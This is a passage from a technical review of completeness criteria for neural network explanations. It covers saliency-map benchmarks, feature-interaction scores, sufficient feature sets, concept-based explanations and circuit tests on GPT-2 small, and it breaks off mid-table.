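The second experiment used remove-and-retrain, a test that Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2018. It blacks out the highest-scoring pixels in every image in a dataset, trains a new network on the damaged images, and measures its accuracy. Black pixels aren't unfamiliar to the new network because it was trained on them. If accuracy falls sharply, the missing pixels must have contained information that the rest of the image couldn't replace. Srinivas and Fleuret ran the test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small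 photographs in 100 classes, using a nine-layer VGG network and averaging three runs. Accuracy fell further with FullGrad than with Grad-CAM, the gradient, Integrated Gradients or a squared version of SmoothGrad.

Retraining has the drawback of producing a different network. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the new network can use parts of the image that the original ignored and can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. The test therefore measures where the dataset's information is located as much as which parts of the image the original network used.

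### FullGrad's experiments on handwritten digits

The paper's supplement reports two more experiments on MNIST, with less favourable results. The first, digit flipping, comes from the DeepLIFT paper. It erases the pixels that count as evidence for 8 and against 3, with the aim of turning an image of an 8 into a 3. The score is the resulting change in the log-odds between the two digits, and higher is better. The second experiment again removes the lowest-scoring pixels, and lower is better. The ordinary FullGrad took absolute values here but didn't rescale the maps, while a second version kept the signs. The table gives means and standard deviations.

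| Method | Digit flipping | 50% of pixels removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 ± 8.21 | 0.82 ± 0.28 | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 1.12 ± 0.42 |
| Gradient | 11.92 ± 17.99 | 0.29 ± 0.22 | 0.52 ± 0.27 | 0.88 ± 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.81 ± 20.11 | 0 ± 0 | 0.004 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.33 |
| FullGrad | 8.26 ± 21.44 | 0.06 ± 0.13 | 0.08 ± 0.11 | 0.55 ± 0.30 |
| FullGrad without absolute values | 12.93 ± 18.20 | 0.19 ± 0.19 | 0.34 ± 0.23 | 0.63 ± 0.27 |

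In digit flipping, ordinary FullGrad does better only than random removal. This is expected, because the task depends on telling evidence for a digit from evidence against it, and taking absolute values erases that difference. Keeping the signs gives the highest mean. But every standard deviation in this column is larger than its mean, and the lead over the plain gradient is only 1.01, about an eighteenth of either method's standard deviation. With independent samples, a gap of that size would reach two standard errors only with roughly 2,600 images per method. Comparing both methods on the same images could require fewer. The order of the top methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

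Integrated Gradients scores best at every level of the pixel test. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that MNIST suits the method because nearly all its pixels are black or white and a removed pixel becomes black. The perfect score at 50% requires hardly any information about the network. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores exactly zero, and well over half of a typical digit image is black, so the test "removes" pixels that are already black and the image doesn't change. Using the digit image itself as the saliency map would give the same result.

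Lucatelli and colleagues guarded against this in their own deletion tests by adding a control that ranks inputs by size. They deleted parts of the weather data in order of Integrated Gradients score, in order of size, and at random, replacing each deleted value with its average in the training data. They also deleted each of the 166 input fields (one variable at one time, over the whole globe) separately, and compared the change in the forecast with the field's score. The Integrated Gradients scores predicted these changes better than size did. Gradient × input also performed well, as it had in the randomisation tests, but its scores don't add up to the change in output, so neither result is evidence of completeness.

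### Independent evidence on FullGrad

FullGrad includes biases because full-gradients need them for completeness. Grabska-Barwińska's results cast doubt on the benefit, since making a network's input scores complete by removing its biases didn't improve its best maps.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review for people who analyse images of tissue, says that FullGrad has a higher resolution than Grad-CAM and satisfies a completeness axiom, although only the full-gradients satisfy it, not the saliency map made from them. The review doesn't treat the published benchmarks as sufficient, and advises users to compare FullGrad with Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on their own model, check that its maps remain stable between sites, and report how they processed the maps. The MNIST results show why the processing should be reported. Dropping the absolute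 values moved FullGrad from below the plain gradient to above it in digit flipping, but made it worse at every level of the pixel test.

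## When the explanation is a set of input features

The pixel-removal tests use a saliency map only to decide which pixels to keep. Some methods, such as L2X, skip the scores and return the chosen features directly. The explanation is then a set, such as three words of a review or one region of a photograph, and Srinivas and Fleuret's definition of completeness doesn't apply to it.

A set of features has no scores to add up, and no other decoder could recover the network's output from it. An input with two features has only four possible sets: neither feature, the first, the second, or both. For a given input, a fixed decoder can therefore return at most four numbers, but the networks f, f + 1, f + 2, f + 3 and f + 4 have five different outputs. With D features there are 2ᴰ sets, which is still finite, so no method that returns a set is complete. The same is true of methods that return a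 circuit, which is a subset of a network's components.

The usual solution to this problem is to use the network itself as the decoder. This means keeping the chosen features, replacing the others with baseline values, and running the network on the masked input. For maps, a decoder that contains the network makes completeness trivial because it can ignore the map. Here, the network receives only part of the input, so the test is trivial only if the set contains every feature. Most definitions therefore also require the set to be as small as possible.

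### AND and OR

Features may also matter only in combination. For example, AND (x₁x₂) and OR (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) have identical Integrated Gradients maps at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0).

Shapley values, which SHAP uses, don't distinguish AND from OR either. Switching on the two features one at a time raises the output from 0 to 1 at the second step for AND and at the first step for OR. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature ½ in both cases.

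Masked inputs can distinguish the functions. When only x₁ is kept, AND outputs 0 and OR outputs 1.

### One score for every subset

An explanation can retain this information by giving a score to every subset of features. The standard choice is the Harsanyi dividend, which comes from game theory. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values on a DNN?* describes it as the additional benefit from a group of features working together, compared with what they bring alone or in smaller groups (*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) is the work's short title). If v(L) is the output when only the features in L are kept, the dividend of a set S is

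I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L),

where the sum runs over all subsets L of S, and |S| is the number of features in S. For a pair, this is the output with both features, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither.

| Features kept | AND: output | AND: dividend | OR: output | OR: dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
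| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The output on any masked input is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of the kept features. For OR with both features kept, this gives 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) proves that this always holds. Expanding the sum for a set T leaves only v(T), because the output for every smaller set appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign. According to *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), no other choice of coefficients recovers the output on every masked input.

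Shapley values divide each set's dividend equally among its members. In OR, x₁ gets its own dividend of 1 plus half of the pair's −1, for a total of ½. In AND, x₁ also gets ½, which is half of the pair's 1, so the division loses the information that distinguishes the two functions.

The dividends recover so much because there is one for every subset of the features, and an input with 20 features has more than a million subsets. They are the masked outputs in another form, so they are useful as an explanation only if most of them are zero or close to it. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, give an example with three players, who are worth 1, 2 and 4 on their own. The pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are worth 3, 5 and 7, and all three players together are worth 8. The only non-zero dividends are 1, 2 and 4 for the single players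 and 1 for the pair {2, 3}. They show that the example is a sum of individual values plus one interaction, which is hard to see from the original values.

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) shortens such lists by adding a second kind of score, which counts if any of its features is present. OR then needs one score of 1 for the pair instead of three scores (1, 1 and −1). But the explanation is no longer unique, since both descriptions of OR are exact, so the method searches for the description with the fewest sizeable scores.

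Scores for large sets are also sensitive to noise. The dividend of a ten-feature set combines 1,024 outputs, so errors of 0.01 in each could add up to more than 10.

### Sufficient sets and necessary sets

Most researchers want a shorter explanation than a list of dividends. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines two properties of a set of input features. A set is ε-sufficient if keeping only its features leaves the output within ε of the original. It is ε-necessary if removing only its features brings the output within ε of the baseline output. The table applies both definitions to AND and OR at (1, 1), with ε = 0 and a baseline of (0, 0).

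| Set | AND: sufficient | AND: necessary | OR: sufficient | OR: necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | no | yes | yes | no |
| {x₂} | no | yes | yes | no |
| {x₁, x₂} | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Neither sufficiency nor necessity is enough by itself. For OR, a search for the smallest sufficient set returns {x₁} or {x₂}, and someone who sees only {x₁} would wrongly conclude that x₂ didn't matter. For AND, a search for the smallest necessary set also leaves out one of the two features.

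*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls a set of pixels complete if it is sufficient and necessary for the network's classification, and no larger than it needs to be. The paper also adapts Srinivas and Fleuret's property, calling a set 1-complete if it is complete and the network gives it the same score as the original image. Running the network on the kept pixels then recovers the score as well as the label. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies complete sets to medical images.

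But this definition can't distinguish AND from OR. In both, the only sufficient and necessary set is {x₁, x₂}, and it recovers the score of 1 exactly. The set correctly includes every feature that contributed, but omits how they combine.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* also proposes a compromise that minimises a weighted sum of the two errors. With equal weights, {x₁} scores ½ for both AND and OR, and {x₁, x₂} scores 0 for both. Reporting the two errors separately is more informative because it shows how {x₁} differs between the two functions. Its sufficiency error is 1 for AND and 0 for OR, while its necessity error is 0 for AND and 1 for OR.

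### Collections of sufficient sets

AND and OR differ in their full lists of minimal sufficient sets. AND has one set, {x₁, x₂}, and OR has two, {x₁} and {x₂}. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines the complete reason for a decision as all of its minimal sufficient sets joined by "or". The complete reason is "x₁ and x₂" for AND and "x₁ or x₂" for OR.

The list can be extremely long for a network with many features. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, therefore look for sufficient sets that don't overlap. They assume that a decision depends on whether the output reaches some threshold, and ask for a collection with three properties:

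1. Each set reaches the threshold by itself.
2. No smaller part of any set does.
3. The features outside the collection do not reach the threshold.

They call the third property completeness. It ensures that no sufficient evidence remains outside the collection.

The algorithm masks features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the output least. It then restores features in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold again, and the restored features form the first set. It masks that set and repeats on the remaining features. For OR, it finds two sets of one feature each. For AND, it finds a single set containing both features, so the collections of sets distinguish the two functions.

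But requiring the sets not to overlap can leave out a feature the network uses. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives an example with the complete reason "x and (y or z)", where the minimal sufficient sets are {x, y} and {x, z}. If Carter and colleagues' algorithm finds {x, y} first, it masks both features, and the search ends because z alone isn't sufficient. The resulting collection meets the third condition but omits z, which could have replaced y. A network that computes "x and y" and ignores z would have the same collection.

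The sets show which evidence is enough for a particular network's decision. Carter and colleagues trained two kinds of network to predict how reviewers would rate a beer's aroma, and two kinds to recognise handwritten digits. The networks in each pair performed similarly, but a set that was sufficient for one was usually insufficient for the other. A few connected strokes were enough for one digit network to recognise a 4, while the other used pixels spread over the whole digit. Carter and colleagues also took the words that Integrated Gradients and LIME scored highest in the beer reviews, selecting as many as the sufficient sets contained. The network's output on these words alone often fell far short of the threshold.

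### Why preserving the output is only half the test

A small sufficient set does not prove that its features caused the decision, because one can often find such a set for a wrong label too, as Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) show in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*. In one of their examples, a network gave a photograph of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". They looked for pixels that supported each label and replaced the rest with grey. The pixels for "bird" kept that label's probability at about 0.90, averaged over different numbers of kept pixels. The pixels for "frog" raised the probability of "frog" to about 0.71.

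The mask itself can partly explain this, because the positions of the grey pixels carry a signal. The problem also occurs in a simple sum. Suppose four features contribute 3, 2, −1 and −2, and the decision is positive because the total is 2. Keeping only the first two features leaves the decision positive, but keeping only the last two makes it negative.

Gupta and colleagues compare a saliency map to a proof that the network assigns a certain label, and use "complete" and "sound" in the logical sense. Researchers test only completeness when they check that a masked image keeps its label. To test soundness, they must try to justify other labels with the same method and check that this fails.

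Their measures start from g, the average probability of a label as one keeps the highest-scoring pixel, then the top two, and so on up to the whole image. If f is the label's probability on the original image, then

completeness = min(g/f, 1) and soundness = min(f/g, 1).

Setting minimum values for probabilities keeps very small ones from dominating the results. Each image's score is its worst score over all labels, and the final score is the average of these scores over all images.

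For one photograph of a desk with a computer on it, the network gives "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. The table compares an earlier method by Phang and colleagues with two versions of Gupta and colleagues' method, which differ in how strongly they favour smooth masks.

| Method | g for "desk" | g for "desktop computer" | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger smoothing | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
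| Weaker smoothing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

Weaker smoothing looks best on completeness alone, but its mask for "desktop computer" more than doubles that label's probability compared with the original image.

Completeness alone sets only a lower limit on g, but if both scores equal 1, then g = f for every label except the very improbable ones, so the masked images recover the network's original probabilities. In this respect, the two measures together are closer to Srinivas and Fleuret's definition than sufficiency is, although the decoder still requires the network.

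Perfect scores are not always possible. For AND, keeping one feature gives 0 and keeping both gives 1, so g is ½ whichever feature comes first, and completeness can't exceed ½. For OR, g is 1. A low score may therefore mean that the network needs many features together, rather than that the map ranks them badly.

Gupta and colleagues' method learns a mask for each label. It pastes the kept pixels onto other images from the training data and adjusts the mask to make the label probable, while penalizing large or ragged masks. They tested it on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

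| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| … with a finer mask | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| … with weaker smoothing | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| … with grey in place of other images | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Gradient × input | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Blob in the centre of the image | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Making masks coarse and smooth lowers completeness only a little and raises soundness a lot, which means it is harder to use them to justify a wrong label. Researchers had previously justified such masks by saying that they look more natural to people, but the gain in soundness is a reason that doesn't depend on human taste.

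However, a method can score well on soundness without searching for evidence for wrong labels. Random maps score 0.69, higher than two versions of the learned masks, because a map that supports no label doesn't support wrong ones either. Phang and colleagues' method computes a mask only for the top label and reuses it for all the others. When Gupta and colleagues did the same with their own masks, soundness rose sharply and completeness didn't fall. They suggest also measuring how well a method supports the less probable labels, which exposes methods that don't search for evidence for them. In logic, soundness means that no proof of a false statement exists, whereas this score covers only the proofs that one method produces.

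*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) applies similar criteria to a pair of programs, one that selects features and one that uses them to classify the input. If both criteria hold, the paper can bound how often the selected features occur in inputs of the wrong class.

### Matching the output on many subsets

Gupta and colleagues use a map only to rank pixels. *Soft Local Completeness* (Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, 2025) returns to maps whose scores add up to the network's output, but requires this for parts of the image as well as the whole. It does so because a flat map, which gives every pixel the same score, can be additively complete but explains nothing.

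For a mask m, let r(m) be the network's response, meaning its probability for the class on the masked image minus its probability on a black image. The completeness gap is

r(m) − (sum of the scores of the pixels that m keeps).

If the gap is zero for the mask that keeps every feature, the map is additively complete with a baseline. Weiss Haddad and colleagues want the gap to be small for many other masks too.

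They illustrate the idea with a photograph of an owl. The network's response is 0.8 for the full image and for three versions with different regions blacked out. In each version, the scores of the visible pixels must add up to 0.8, as they do for the full image, so the scores of the hidden pixels must add up to 0. If no score is negative, every hidden pixel scores 0. All of the 0.8 therefore lies in the area visible in all four images, a central strip that contains the owl. The four conditions don't determine how to divide the 0.8 within the strip.

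**The loss.** The method, called SLOC, starts with random scores and adjusts them to minimise

(1/2N) Σ (gap for m)² / |m|,

where N is the number of masks and |m| is the number of pixels that m keeps. Two further terms favour maps that are smooth and have few large scores. Dividing by |m| has a convenient effect when there is only one mask. If four visible pixels have scores that total 0.4 and the response is 0.8, a step of size 1 adds 0.1 to each pixel and closes the gap exactly. With many masks, each pixel's score moves by the average of what the masks call for.

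SLOC uses 1,000 random masks made of square patches and takes 500 adjustment steps. The network processes each masked image once, before the adjustment begins, so the method needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

The gaps between summed scores and responses can't all be zero when either of two parts of an image is enough for a high response, as with OR. The *Soft Local Completeness* supplement has an example with two copies of the same bird, one in each half of the image. The response is 0.9999 for the whole image, 0.9992 for the left half and 0.9955 for the right half. If the scores in each half added up to that half's response, the scores for the whole image would total 1.9947, almost twice its response.

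Exact agreement is possible only when the features don't interact, meaning that every Harsanyi dividend for two or more features is zero. A mask that keeps a single feature fixes that feature's score, which must equal the response to that feature alone. For larger masks to agree as well, the response to any group of features must equal the sum of the responses to each member alone. With D features, there are 2ᴰ − 1 conditions and only D scores to meet them.

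*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) studies how large the errors must be and addresses the problem by scoring groups of features. For functions with two product terms, it conjectures that the smallest possible total error over all subsets grows exponentially, by about 22% with each added feature. But each added feature also doubles the number of subsets, so the average error per subset shrinks if the conjecture holds.

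SLOC finds the best compromise, which distinguishes AND from OR. If we use only the three masks that keep x₁, x₂ or both, and ignore the two extra terms in the loss, the loss is smallest when each feature scores ¼ for AND and ¾ for OR. The totals are ½ and 1½, while both functions output 1. The map is no longer additively complete, but the mismatch is informative. A total below the output suggests that the features are needed together, and a total above it suggests that they can replace each other.

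**Results.** A common test adds pixels to a black image, highest score first, then removes them from the full image in the same order. With a good map, the probability of the class rises quickly in the first case and falls quickly in the second. The table gives the difference between the two average probabilities, in percentage points, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. LTX trains a second network to produce masks.

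| Method | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| SLOC | 51.4 | 50.0 |
| LTX | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.9 | 44.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 32.9 | 29.4 |
| FullGrad | 22.4 | 42.0 |

Grad-CAM does much better than Integrated Gradients, even though Integrated Gradients is complete with a baseline and Grad-CAM is not. Weiss Haddad and colleagues conclude that completeness over the whole image is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

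SLOC's lead is partly to be expected, because the method fits its scores to the network's outputs on partly blackened images, and the test measures outputs on the same kind of image. A fairer comparison is FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds from which a beak or a wing can be removed without leaving a black hole. The networks tested on it were trained on images that included such birds. SLOC still had the highest overall score there, but its lead was smaller, with 0.78 against 0.73 for the next method on ResNet-50 and 0.88 against 0.87 on a vision transformer.

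### How to fill in the missing features

All these definitions depend on the values that replace missing features. For AND at the input (1, 1), if the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), keeping only x₂ gives an output of 1. The dividend of x₂ is then 1 and the pair's dividend is 0, so the interaction disappears.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency. Suppose a network answers "yes" when x₁ − x₂ is positive, and we keep only x₁ from the input (3, 1).

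- **Baseline sufficiency** uses one fixed replacement. If x₂ becomes 0, the difference is 3, so {x₁} is sufficient.
- **Probabilistic sufficiency** draws the replacement at random and requires the answer to stay the same with a certain probability. If x₂ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, the answer stays "yes" three quarters of the time.
- **Robust sufficiency** requires the answer to stay the same for every replacement within some distance of the original. If x₂ may move by up to 1, the difference is at least 1, so {x₁} is sufficient. If x₂ may move by up to 3, it can reach 4, and {x₁} is not sufficient.

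Experiments have produced different results on how much the choice of replacement values matters. Carter and colleagues found that average values and randomly drawn values changed the predictions by about the same amount, though zeros changed them more. Gupta and colleagues found that completeness fell from 0.84 to 0.64 when they used plain grey instead of other images as the replacement while learning the masks.

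As in the pixel-removal tests, masked inputs can be unlike anything in the training data, whatever values replace the missing features. Bassan and colleagues therefore train networks on masked inputs. Their network outputs a class and a set of features, then classifies again from that set alone. Training rewards small sets and agreement between the two classifications. Masked inputs are then part of the training data, but selection and classification are trained together, as in L2X, and nothing in the training objective prevents the network from encoding the class in its choice of features.

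### Provably sufficient sets

Robust sufficiency removes the need to choose one replacement, but trial runs can't establish it because there are infinitely many replacements to try. Researchers therefore use verifiers, programs that prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a region. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which starts with all the features fixed and tries freeing them one by one, leaving a feature free whenever the verifier proves that the answer can't change. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) notes that the verifier's queries are closely related, since they differ only in which features are fixed.

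The result is subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it is sufficient, but a different sufficient set may have fewer features. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if x₁ is on or if x₂ and x₃ are both on, and the input has all three on. The procedure ends with {x₂, x₃} if it releases x₁ first, but with the smaller set {x₁} if it releases x₂ first.

Finding the smallest set is much harder. Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for baseline sufficiency and belongs to a harder class for robust sufficiency. Even subset-minimal sets can be hard to find when sufficiency is probabilistic, because adding a feature can make a sufficient set insufficient. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can find these sets for individual neural network predictions unless P = NP.

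The difficulty comes largely from interactions between features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) considers networks that compute a separate function of each feature and add the results, so the verifier can calculate how far each feature alone could lower the score. Suppose the score is 5, the answer changes below 0, and four features could lower the score by 1, 2, 3 and 6. One can release the first two, which lower it by at most 3 together, but releasing the third as well could lower it by 6 and change the answer. The third and fourth features therefore form a smallest sufficient set. The number of verifier calls grows only in proportion to the number of features.

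*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that this advantage disappears once the network can also add functions of small groups of features. Finding the smallest set is then as hard as for a general network, even if the groups have a fixed maximum size. The paper also gives efficient methods for networks whose groups overlap only a little, and for a stricter property, strong sufficiency, which lets a missing feature take a different value in each group.

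In the paper's example, x₂ is missing and belongs to two groups. The groups contribute −2 and 3 if x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the kept features are sufficient. Strong sufficiency also covers the case where x₂ is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. The total is then −4, so the set is not strongly sufficient. Every strongly sufficient set is sufficient, but the smallest strongly sufficient set may be larger than the smallest sufficient one. In experiments on nine benchmarks, the two methods still found significantly smaller sets than the one-by-one procedure.

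## When the explanation is a set of concepts or network components

A few patches of a photograph may be enough for a network to classify it as a zebra, but they don't show whether the network detected stripes, a mane or dry grass. To find out, researchers base explanations on what happens inside the network. Some use concepts, which are patterns of activity that a person can recognise from examples, and others use circuits, which are sets of connected network components. As with a list of pixels, no fixed decoder recovers the output from a list of concepts or components, so researchers have again changed what an explanation has to recover.

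### Concepts that restore the network's accuracy

In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020) represent a concept as a direction in the activations of one intermediate layer. In an image network, each position in the layer responds to one patch of the image. A patch's score for a concept is the dot product of its activations with the concept's direction, or zero if that product is below a threshold. They then scale each patch's vector of scores to length 1 and collect the scores for all patches in a list, v(x).

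The layers above, h, turn activations into class probabilities. To test a set of concepts, one trains a function g that turns the scores back into activations, and lets h finish the calculation. The completeness of the set is

η = (a − r) / (a₀ − r),

where a is the best accuracy that any g achieves with h(g(v(x))), a₀ is the network's own accuracy, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a network with ten classes is right 90% of the time, and its accuracy from the concept scores alone is 74%. Guessing is right 10% of the time, so η = 0.64/0.80 = 0.8.

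Completeness is scored for a set of concepts as a whole. Suppose a network answers "yes" when an odd number of three concepts are present, and each is independently present half the time. Knowing whether two of them are present still leaves both answers equally likely, so any two concepts have a completeness of 0, while all three have a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues use a similar example to argue against methods that score concepts one at a time.

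A guessing term r of 50% is too low when one answer is more common than the other. If a network answers "yes" only when both of two such concepts are present, a decoder given no concepts can always answer "no" and be right 75% of the time, so the empty explanation gets a completeness of 0.5. Setting r to the accuracy of always giving the most common answer would fix this.

In their own method, Yeh and colleagues train the concept directions and g together so that h gives the correct label a high probability. Other terms in the training objective keep each concept close to its most similar patches and different from the other concepts. They tested it on three kinds of data.

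- **Artificial images.** Each image had up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. People looked at the patches nearest to each discovered concept and named the shape they had in common. They found all five relevant shapes with this method, and on average 3.9 with principal component analysis and 3.8 with k-means clustering.
- **Animal photographs.** The method found 53 distinct concepts for a network that recognises 50 kinds of animal. Ten people tried to pick, from three patches, the one that belonged to a concept. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 60% for k-means.
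- **Film reviews.** Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a network that was right 90% of the time, which means that the concept scores alone gave an accuracy of about 89%. Adding phrases typical of the most negative concept to the reviews lowered the average predicted score from 0.52 to 0.10, while random sentences left it at 0.50.

Shapley values also divide the completeness score among the concepts. For the film reviews, the four shares add up to 0.90, but they should add up to the full score of 0.97.

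### How concept scores leak the label

A completeness of 0.97 doesn't establish that the network's decisions depend on the ideas people see in the four concepts. Yeh and colleagues don't discuss this problem, but it follows from their definition. The function g receives exact numbers, while a person understands a concept by a name, such as "stripes", and thinks of it as present or absent.

Suppose every patch in a set of zebra photographs scores 0.80 for stripes and 0.60 for grass, and every patch in a set of tiger photographs scores 0.78 for stripes and 0.63 for grass. Because g can separate the two sets with a threshold of 0.79 on the stripes score, the two concepts have a completeness of 1. Yet someone who knows only that both concepts are present can't tell the animals apart.

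The positions of the concepts can also leak the label. One layer in the paper has 49 patches, so four concepts produce 196 numbers for each image. A direction that is active in one corner for zebras and in another for tigers would encode the label, much as L2X's choice of pixel did. Here too, training adjusts the code and its decoder together.

Passing the result through h does little to stop g from doing the classification itself. If some pattern of activations makes h predict "tiger", g can classify first and then output that pattern. The score also compares the decoder's predictions with the true labels rather than with the network's predictions. A network and a decoder that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of the inputs.

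Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a set of concepts has high completeness but makes no sense to people, the network may be using ideas that are hard to explain. Leakage is another possible explanation. One could test for it by replacing each score with "present" or "absent", discarding the positions, and retraining g. In the zebra example, completeness would fall from 1 to 0.

### Circuits that match the model after removals

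Researchers can test a circuit without training a decoder by switching off the rest of the network and running what remains. Wang, Variengien and colleagues did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) with GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads (the units that move information between words). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They traced this ability to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

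To switch off a head, they replaced its activity with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They measured performance by the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. Let F(C) be the average of this difference when only the circuit C is running, and F(M) the average for the whole model M. The symbol ∖ means "without". They ask for three properties:

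- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is a subset K of the others such that |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Completeness means that the circuit and the model still agree after one removes the same components from both. Faithfulness is the case where no components are removed.

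An example with two redundant components shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose P and Q each output 1 when running and 0 when removed, and the model's output is 1 − ReLU(1 − P − Q). The output is 1 if at least one component is running. The table compares two proposed circuits with the model.

| Removed (K) | Model | Circuit {P} | Circuit {P, Q} |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 |
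| Q | 1 | not in the circuit | 1 |
| P and Q | 0 | not in the circuit | 0 |

The circuit {P} reproduces the model's output exactly, so it is perfectly faithful. But it is not complete, because removing P reduces the circuit's output to 0 while the model still outputs 1 through Q. The circuit {P, Q} agrees with the model in every row, so it is complete. It is also minimal. Removing P alone changes nothing, but the definition allows removing Q first, and removing P then changes the output from 1 to 0.

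GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. The final circuit's average was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backups came closer, within 0.1, but was easier to show incomplete.

### Testing without checking every subset

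A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and testing each one means running the model on a collection of sentences, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. They removed ten random subsets and each functional group of heads, and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. They then built subsets one head at a time, always choosing the head that made the difference largest. This search found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance, so the circuit failed the test. The simpler circuit did about as badly on these subsets.

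Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, consider random sampling too unreliable. They instead remove the whole circuit and measure how well the rest of the model does the task. If the circuit is complete, the rest should do no better than guessing. In Wang and colleagues' terms, this test checks only the subset K = C.

The table gives the paper's results for GPT-2 small. ACDC is an earlier method that tests connections one by one. DiscoGP is the paper's own method, shown here in the version that removes both weights and connections.

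| Task | Method | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | ACDC | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Grammatical agreement | DiscoGP | 98.0% | 26.0% |
| Indirect objects (Mary and John) | ACDC | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| Indirect objects (Mary and John) | DiscoGP | 100% | 49.2% |
| Factual questions | ACDC | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Factual questions | DiscoGP | 98.5% | 0.3% |

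DiscoGP has an advantage on this test because its training objective includes the performance of the model without the circuit. Its 26% on grammatical agreement is also a weaker result than it looks, because the remaining model still contains a good deal of information about the correct form. The task is a choice between two forms, such as "themselves" and "herself", so guessing would be right half the time, while reversing the remaining model's answers would be right 74% of the time.

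Removing the whole circuit at once can also hide an omission. Suppose three components P, Q and R each output 1, and the model outputs 1 if at least two of them are running. The circuit {Q, R} is faithful, and the model without it has only P left and outputs 0, so the circuit passes both tests. But if one removes only Q from both, the circuit outputs 0 and the model, which still has P and R, outputs 1. The circuit is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' definition because it omits P.

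Results also depend on how one removes a component. Yu and colleagues set it to zero, whereas Wang and colleagues avoid this because later layers may rely on the component's average activity. Yu and colleagues reply that on the task with Mary and John, averaged activity had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the original, so it may still carry information about the answer. But this is weak evidence, because similar activity can encode different answers. For example, the lists (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they encode opposite answers if the answer depends on the sign of the second number.

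### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces incompleteness to the direction in which most methods search. These methods use noising, which starts with the model running normally and corrupts one connection at a time. Denoising starts with every connection corrupted and restores them one at a time. The table shows both for three small gates, each with two inputs. In the ADDER gate, the inputs contribute 1 and 1.5.

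| Gate | Both inputs | First only | Second only | Neither | Noising one input changes the output | Denoising one input changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
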